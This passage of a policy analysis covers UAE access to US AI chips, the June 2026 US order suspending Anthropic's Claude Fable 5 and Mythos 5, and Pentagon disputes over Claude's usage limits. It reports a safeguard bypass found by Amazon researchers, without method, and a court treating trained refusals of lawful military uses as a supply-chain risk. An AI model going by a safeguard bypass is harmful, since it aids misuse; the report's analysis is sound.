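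The White House denies any conflict of interest. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump family members or World Liberty executives. The public record shows that the payment was made and when, but not that it influenced the decisions on chips. The UAE had been asking for chips since the Biden administration, and its money and military help could explain the rule on their own, though the payment could also have contributed.

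### Why Saudi Arabia got less

Saudi Arabia started from the same position as the UAE. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) treats the licences of November 2025 as part of a broader American policy of "Compute Diplomacy". Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns, plans 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* (2026). But the July rule gave Saudi Arabia nothing, so Humain still depends on a licence that Washington can revoke.

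The war came after the licences and before the rule, which supports the idea that Emirati help against Iran explains why the UAE and Saudi Arabia were treated differently. Park gives other possible reasons, including that the UAE has the closer formal defence relationship and that BIS keeps an officer there who works with local authorities against smuggling. It is not clear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Links to China are a weaker explanation because, although Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, some Emirati state funds still invest in China.

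Park contrasts the UAE's standing status with a Saudi licence that "may be ephemeral". The contrast fairly describes the Emirati government's position, but it overstates how secure G42's position is, because G42's approval has an end date.

### Megawatts and chips

Most of the campus, everything beyond the 1 gigawatt of Stargate UAE, is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The builders expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026, but in late October it was unclear how far they had got. An executive of a state-owned AI company said that work had never stopped and that this first part was nearly finished (El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*).

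The research firm TrendForce estimates that a server with 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would run about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. The same arithmetic gives rough figures for the rest:

| | Power | GB300 chips | State of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's licence of November 2025 | 68 MW | 35,000 | First chips in the country by May 2026 |
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 100,000 | Due in 2026 |
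| All of Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 510,000 | Under construction |
| Whole campus | 5,000 MW | 2.6 million | Mostly on paper |

The chip counts are upper estimates because they assume that no power is used for cooling. Importing 500,000 chips a year, as in the preliminary deal, would fill the campus in about five years.

Even the smaller numbers of chips would be enough to train an advanced model. A GB300 is about as fast as a B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about two months. G42's 35,000 would take about six months if used for nothing else. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could do it in 24 days.

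The reported division of chips is between owners, so it gives little indication of how much of this capacity would serve the UAE. If it applied to the first 200 megawatts, G42 would have 40 megawatts and American companies 160, but an American company could sell computing power to an Emirati ministry, and G42 could sell it to customers abroad. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Al Otaiba says that the campus could serve about half the world's population. Both have an interest in making the project sound important, and we can't tell from either claim how much capacity the Emirati government can count on when demand is high.

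The UAE has an advantage in electricity, though the campus needs a lot of it. The country's data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025. Stargate UAE alone would use almost 9 a year at full load, and the whole campus about 44, a quarter of what the country consumes now. The National describes two new projects to help meet this demand, a gas plant and a solar plant with batteries, each of which should supply 1 gigawatt. Because state-backed companies plan both the power stations and much of the demand, they can move faster than American developers who wait years for a grid connection.

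### What the chips have added so far

The military benefit of the chips is still mostly potential. The Emirati armed forces can now import AI chips without a licence, but that does not mean they can use them well in a war. The UAE fought Iran before the July rule and before any of Stargate UAE was due to open, so the war is not evidence that the campus made the country stronger. Reuters reports that officials are considering putting data centres for military and other highly sensitive data inside mountains, which suggests that they expect to use AI for defence. The easier access to missile and drone technology may well help Emirati forces sooner than the chips do.

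There is more evidence of economic use. The state oil company ADNOC says it has more than 200 AI applications running or in development, and it monitors over 120 drilling rigs from one centre. Much of its existing AI work began before the new chips arrived. In November 2026 it agreed with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production. UA.News reports a forecast by ADNOC that it will prepare complex plans in hours instead of months. The Abu Dhabi government is also working with OpenAI to put regulations into a form that AI systems can process, and has started a pilot on food imports.

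The UAE's diplomatic ambition is to become a supplier itself. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, says it exports models so that countries unable to build their own can use them (Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026)). If other countries came to depend on Emirati computing power, the UAE could ask for something in return. So far the plans are ahead of the results. In October 2026 G42 signed agreements with partners in Greece that could lead to a computing site there, but it had not yet announced the site's location, capacity or cost (EconoTimes' *G42 Explores Proposed Greek AI Factory as Terms Remain Open* (2026)). G42 would also be reselling computing power that the US government can restrict, so its customers would depend on the United States as well.

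The UAE has gained influence in Washington mainly by offering money and military help. Its access to American chips is more a result of that influence than a source of it.

### Data centres within range of missiles

In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon was still reporting disrupted services in the region, and said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also come under attack.

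The strikes are poor evidence for the theory of preventive war. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes, and it fired at several Gulf states that host American forces. Its Revolutionary Guards said they hit the Bahrain data centre because it had helped provide intelligence to the US military. Whether or not it had, a data centre that serves an enemy's armed forces is an attractive target even if it doesn't change the long-term balance of power.

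This vulnerability makes the chips less valuable in a conflict. Suppose they would raise a recipient's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.6, but its rival has an even chance of destroying them at the start. The recipient's chance then rises only to 0.5. The rival also gains a reason to strike the data centre before the chips can help. Iran showed that a rival can also take away a recipient's computing power, whereas before this war the main threat seemed to be the supplier.

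Data and models are easier to protect than hardware because they can be copied. A customer that had kept a second copy of its files elsewhere could recover them after the strikes on Amazon, but could not recover a destroyed chip. Companies like Amazon can also move customers' work to another country. A government that runs its own data centre may have nowhere to move its work, Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM.

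One possible answer is a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad that remains under the owner's law. Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in Luxembourg this way since 2019, but no Gulf state has a digital embassy yet. The difficulty is persuading a host to accept sensitive work it isn't allowed to see.

In September Reuters reported that UAE officials would probably spread the later phases of the campus across the country, and were considering underground buildings, air defences, and backup power and cooling. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Using several sites would limit the damage from one strike, but each site would need its own grid connection and backup systems. The campus would also be worse for large training runs, which work best when chips are close together. Running finished models for many users is easier to split between sites.

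### Does hosting chips make the UAE more independent?

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf states are making themselves part of America's global computing network, and that their energy, money and access to open-source models will gradually give them an autonomy that no single foreign power can fully control. He also sees a "lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf that would make it hard for a future US government to reverse course. Democrats said before the November 2026 midterm elections that they would investigate the chip approvals if they won Congress, but Soliman found a complete reversal hard to imagine.

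Money the UAE has already spent can also weaken its position. Suppose a data centre costs 6 to build and is worth 10 with American chips but only 2 without them. Before construction, the UAE would give up at most 10 − 6 = 4 for a promise of chips, since it could decide not to build. Once it has built the data centre, it can't get the 6 back, and losing the chips would cost it 10 − 2 = 8. A supplier that waits until then can ask for twice as much. The demand that G42 become American came after construction had begun.

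The best reason to believe in lock-in is that American companies have committed money and plans too. If Washington cut off every data centre in the UAE, it would hurt OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft as well as G42. But under the July rule, it can let G42's approval lapse while the eight American companies go on importing chips into the country.

The Emirati government could push back by obstructing American data centres, since it controls the land and much of the electricity supply, but this would put off the investors it wants to attract. EnterpriseAM points out that Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, both investors in G42, have influence in Washington and would lose from a cut-off. American AI developers that rely on Emirati capital might also lose from one. These are good reasons to expect a renewal, but this leverage comes from Emirati money and territory, which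 the UAE had before it hosted any Blackwell chips.

Switching to another source of chips would be difficult. Chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals as Nvidia's, and buying from Huawei would break the promise to cut AI ties with China. Many of the best open-weight models, including Kimi K3, are also Chinese, and it is unclear whether downloading one would count as an AI tie. G42 could run Emirati models, such as Jais, but there is little evidence that they match the leading models.

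Becoming an American company would secure G42's supply of chips but take away much of its independence. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising that their data will stay under their own legal and political control. American investigators with a warrant can demand data from US companies, wherever the companies store it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" G42's sales pitch.

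For now, the UAE is more dependent than autonomous in AI, and the expiry date on G42's approval keeps it that way. Soliman may still be right about the longer run, particularly if the UAE builds up a large stock of chips and learns to run good models on them without American help. Chips that G42 has already imported would keep working if its approval lapsed, so it has a strong reason to import as many as it can house before 6 April.

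## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Customers can't stockpile a hosted model the way G42 can stockpile chips. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing its two most advanced models, Anthropic disabled them for every customer in the world because of an order from the US government. They came back on 1 July. The order was the first use of US export controls to restrict access to a running AI model, and US allies lost access along with everyone else.

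### From release to restoration

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public at twice the price of its Opus models. Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

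At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). This covered foreign citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

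| Period in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Selected network defenders |
| 12–26 June | None | None |
| 26–30 June | None | US organisations on a government list |
| From 1 July | General public, worldwide | US organisations on the list, with other partners to follow |

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, let the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

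### A disputed weakness

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick gave no details in his first letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the danger as grave. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and ordered the restriction only after it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's.

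Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding. It says the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argues that developers would have to stop releasing new models if the government withdrew every model with such a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in which several weaker models, including one from Moonshot AI, found the same flaws.

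Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It is also the source for the claim that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has published no technical evidence of its own to compare with Anthropic's account, and Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns by 26 June.

Banning foreigners is also an odd remedy for weak safeguards, since an American criminal could exploit the same weaknesses. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the government restricted foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool readily available. Tech Policy Press relays another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That would better explain a ban on foreigners, but it comes from a single source.

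### How using a model came to count as an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation. BIS had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The order could apply to people inside the United States because the deemed-export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an American company that shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian engineer in its California office is exporting the design to Canada under this rule.

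Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using the second ground against every foreigner in every country.

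Treating the use of a hosted model as an export was also new, because the user never receives the model. Rozenshtein considers whether the government could have controlled the model's weights or its answers instead. Weights fit export law best, but Anthropic keeps its weights on its servers, so controlling them would affect its foreign employees and hardly any customers. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. Lutnick's order seems to have gone further, covering all foreign use of the models, whatever people asked them.

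BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. This suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

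Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Among other things, they asked whether he had followed the required consultation process, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible on its face. Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days, which relieved Anthropic's customers but left the legal question open.

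### The earlier attempt to control weights

The Biden administration had tried to control exports of model weights in January 2025, in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the framework created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of models whose training took at least 10^26 operations. BIS did not believe that any model existing at the time met the conditions. G42's 35,000 licensed GB300 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

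The rule exempted published weights and the unpublished weights of any model trained with less computation than the most powerful published one, so the effective threshold would have risen as developers released larger open-weight models.

Exporting controlled weights would have required a licence for any destination. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS would have presumed approval for 18 foreign destinations, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and refusal for the rest. A French company using a hosted model would not have needed a licence, because it would not have received any weights. Under the June 2026 order, it needed one, as a Chinese company did.

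In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Legal 500 and Holland & Knight both date the formal rescission to the rule of November 2026, although many accounts call the 2025 announcement a rescission. Classification 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, though he relied on other provisions.

The November rule removed the classification and did not replace it with a general control on access to models. It mainly targets the remote use of chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it requires a licence when someone uses remote computing to train or supply models for companies in China and other listed countries. The rule can therefore affect some hosted models through the chips they run on, but it does not stop a French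 or British company from using Claude.

For now, the US government mostly controls access to models by negotiating with developers. According to Compliance Week, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give federal agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it. NCUSCR, a committee which promotes US-China relations, reports that Congress and the administration were still considering licences and other limits on foreign access after letting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return. BIS could also send another letter.

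### What the shutdown cost

Everyone who used Fable 5 lost it for almost three weeks. Customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services lost it too, because the order bound Anthropic itself. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop work mid-task, but do not estimate the cost.

The withdrawal probably did little harm to most customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for most companies to rebuild much of their work around it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8 or switch to a competitor. A company whose software automatically adopted Anthropic's newest model was more exposed, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out. It had to find every tool that called the disabled model and switch it to another one.

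Mythos 5 was harder to replace, because it gave its users capabilities that Anthropic withheld from the public. American organisations on the government's list regained access after two weeks. When the order ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about its other American and foreign partners. Foreign network defenders therefore had reason to feel singled out, even though the original shutdown affected Americans too.

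Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its most expensive generally available model. It also added a safeguard that blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the method Amazon reported, but interrupts harmless programming work more often. These interruptions affected users everywhere and continued after the suspension.

Claims about lost trust are harder to verify. CEPA, an American think tank on European policy, argues that European and Asian customers are turning to less erratic suppliers and that the United States will struggle to win them back. Rozenshtein warned that lasting restrictions on foreign employees could drive away researchers whom American developers need. Both effects are plausible. A loss of customers would show up in foreign sales, but Anthropic hasn't published figures that separate the order's effect from other influences on the market. The suspension was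 too short to test whether lasting restrictions would drive researchers away.

Anthropic's later prices don't help much either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts the price of that model a fifth below its predecessor's, which could mean that customers had become harder to keep or that the model had become cheaper to run.

### Who gained bargaining power

Only Anthropic publicly conceded anything. It promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, report serious misuse quickly, and provide staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued just before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, so the company was not giving up a position it had defended.

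Still, the US government had shown that it could take a developer's best product off the market within hours, with little direct harm to itself. This probably strengthened its position with other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government did not have to issue a formal order, though OpenAI may have wanted to cooperate anyway while officials worked out the new review process.

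It is less clear that Washington gained anything from its allies. A supplier using a cut-off as leverage has to say what it wants in return, and there is no public sign that the United States asked France or Britain for anything. IAPP therefore rejects describing the episode as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Woodward and Rogoyski expect future access to come with conditions, such as limits on working with Chinese technology companies. The UAE accepted such conditions for its chips, but nobody has documented a similar bargain over Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

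The June order gave allies a reason to prepare for losing access, and Washington got nothing from them in exchange, so it may even have weakened Washington's position. Suppose access to an American model is worth 10 to an ally, the next-best model is worth 7 and switching costs 2. The United States could demand up to 10 − (7 − 2) = 5 for continued access. If the ally then prepares a better substitute, worth 8, and tests it often enough to cut the switching cost to 0.5, that maximum falls to 2.5.

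### What allied governments did

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Three days after the shutdown, France's national advisory council on AI, the French AI and Digital Council, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note calling for Europe to become more autonomous while remaining open to partners. The council saw the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. It also acknowledged that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring large productivity gains yet, which limits how much Europe could have lost in June.

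Leaders of other G7 countries shared the concern, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the blog Virtual Uncle. The report says they feared their economies could come to depend on technology that Washington can withdraw without warning, and that several had already discussed investing in their own AI.

Much of the money for such plans predates the order. The British government set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 and launched its £500 million investment phase in April 2026. The EU's InvestAI programme, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, also came before the order. These plans show that governments were already worried about dependence, but they don't show what the June shutdown changed.

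They also don't promise independence from the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index which found that about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain is buying the ability to run, test and adapt models, and the government doesn't claim more than that in its official plans.

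### The comparison with GPS and Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that states build their own systems or arrange substitutes when a foreign government can revoke their access. Their closest parallel is satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Europe did not want to rely on American assurances, even though it had been allied with Washington for decades.

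The parallel with GPS suggests that the suspension could matter even though it lasted under three weeks. The possibility of losing GPS was enough for Europe to pay for Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even less credible than those about GPS, because access depends on private companies as well as on their government.

But a navigation system is easier to match than a frontier model. Once Galileo's satellites were working, its users could find their position about as well as with GPS. A state that trains a model equal to today's best soon has to train another, at a much higher cost, to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, and a single leading model of late 2027 $1 billion to $3 billion. They estimate that a state could run existing models on its own infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of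 millions of dollars.

Whether to build, hedge or do nothing depends on how long a cut-off is likely to last. Suppose losing American models for a year would cost a country $2 billion, and a domestic system running other models would halve the loss. If the country sees a 10 per cent chance each year of such a cut-off, the domestic system saves it an average of

0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million a year.

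That justifies a system costing $50 million a year. Having its own frontier model would save at most $200 million a year, far less than the model would cost. If cut-offs never lasted longer than the one in June, even the $50 million system would be a poor investment. Losing access for 19 days would cost about $104 million, so halving that cost would save only about $5 million a year on average.

The figures are invented, and a government that feared losing its defences in a war would put the harm much higher. But they suggest why the June suspension is a better argument for hedging than for building. If the suspension was an aberration, it is a weaker argument for either. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have demonstrated it, citing the new arrangements for reviewing models before release. But Washington removed the control on weights in November,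 which suggests that it has not settled on a consistent policy of tighter control.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in the legal publication Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, a country that loses access to a model should eventually find an equivalent elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski accept much of this but note that the country could suffer while it waits, especially if its attackers already have a comparable model.

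They recommend having at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and an open-weight model ready to run at home. A second American supplier would have been enough for most Fable 5 customers in June, because the order applied only to Anthropic. It would not help much if Washington restricted every American developer at once. Such an order would not cover Chinese suppliers, but Beijing could restrict their models too.

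Woodward and Rogoyski also want allies to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand and exemptions for allies. This is hard to reconcile with their view that assurances are never fully credible. A guarantee could still be useful if breaking it had definite consequences for the United States, such as having to pay compensation or giving the ally a matching right to withhold a supply that America needs. The Netherlands has more to bargain with than most countries because ASML is based there. An ally with no comparable supply would have to rely more on its fallback.

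## Microsoft, Anthropic and their military customers

In June 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic's customers because of a weakness in the product. A supplier may also want to restrict a customer because it objects to what the customer is doing. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit over the surveillance of Palestinians. A few months later the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department banned the company from its supply chain.

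### Phone calls on Microsoft's servers

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit. According to Amnesty International's summary, it found that the unit used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store, replay and analyse millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Israel intercepted the calls with its own equipment, put them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Microsoft therefore supplied the storage and computing but did not tap the phones. Storage on that scale lets an intelligence agency go back through the old calls of people it becomes interested in later.

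Much of this rests on unnamed sources. Microsoft (2025) described them as "multiple individuals" when it opened a formal review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The company also said its standard terms prohibit storing data from the mass surveillance of civilians. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Cuts Israeli Defence Services Over Gaza Surveillance* reports that the data supported military operations, without attributing the claim.

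On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled some services. The evidence concerned the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians," Smith told employees, some of whom had protested against the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft kept the rest of the ministry's business. Its cybersecurity services to Israel continued, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

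The recordings may have been gone by then. The Guardian reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. Moving that much data would take about a week at 100 gigabits a second, so the timing is plausible if the unit had a very fast connection.

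If the report is right, the unit kept its archive and mainly lost the use of software it had built around Microsoft's services. It would have had to adapt that software to another cloud, which could have interrupted its work for a while. There is no public evidence that Microsoft's withdrawal ended the surveillance.

### Two limits on Claude

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the Anthropic dispute, and the facts in it are mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

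The department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, with looser terms than the commercial version. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that similar wording go into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

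Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet conduct it reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the surveillance limit on the grounds that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

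Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February. But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department, argues more broadly that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a technology the mission depends on.

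Michael's objection would be serious for any operation that needed an exception, because the department might have to ask a software company for one during an attack. Testing could help settle Anthropic's reliability argument, and the department already tested each Claude model before using it. Testing can't settle the surveillance argument, because the two sides disagree about whether a private company should refuse to help with something the law permits.

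### From ultimatum to ban

At the end of the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop its partners and other federal agencies from working with Anthropic. Alternatively, the government might declare the company essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

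Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found these threats inconsistent because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. But they make sense together as bargaining tactics, because the first gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing and the second suggested that refusing might achieve nothing.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation. He declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work, and that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

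Negotiations continued anyway. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered in a memo that all Anthropic products be removed within 180 days. The California order dates the memo to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, dates it to 6 March.

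OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to an article in The Information that became part of the court record. The article quotes a memo in which Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". Amodei was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

### Two laws and two rulings

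The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
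| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September 2026) |

In San Francisco, the department could not support most of its technical case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

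Lin concluded that Hegseth and Trump had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. She also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, applied a broader law. He held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company might have "noble intentions", but that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim about control after deployment. The majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model,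 the theoretical possibility of updates and some past refusals that the company had since resolved.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that, under the ruling, even a software company that can cut off customers for not paying their bills could count as a supply chain risk, because it could "deny" the government access.

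The courts also disagreed about motive. Katsas saw a contract dispute and noted that the department had worked with Anthropic for years while the company publicly advocated for AI safety. Lin gave more weight to the posts of 27 February, in which Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". Both explanations may be partly right. A refusal to sign is enough to explain why the department would stop buying from Anthropic, but not why it would try to stop thousands of other companies from doing so.

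The second ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

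The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

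Michael has not softened his position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two in the court record.

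### What Claude was worth to the military

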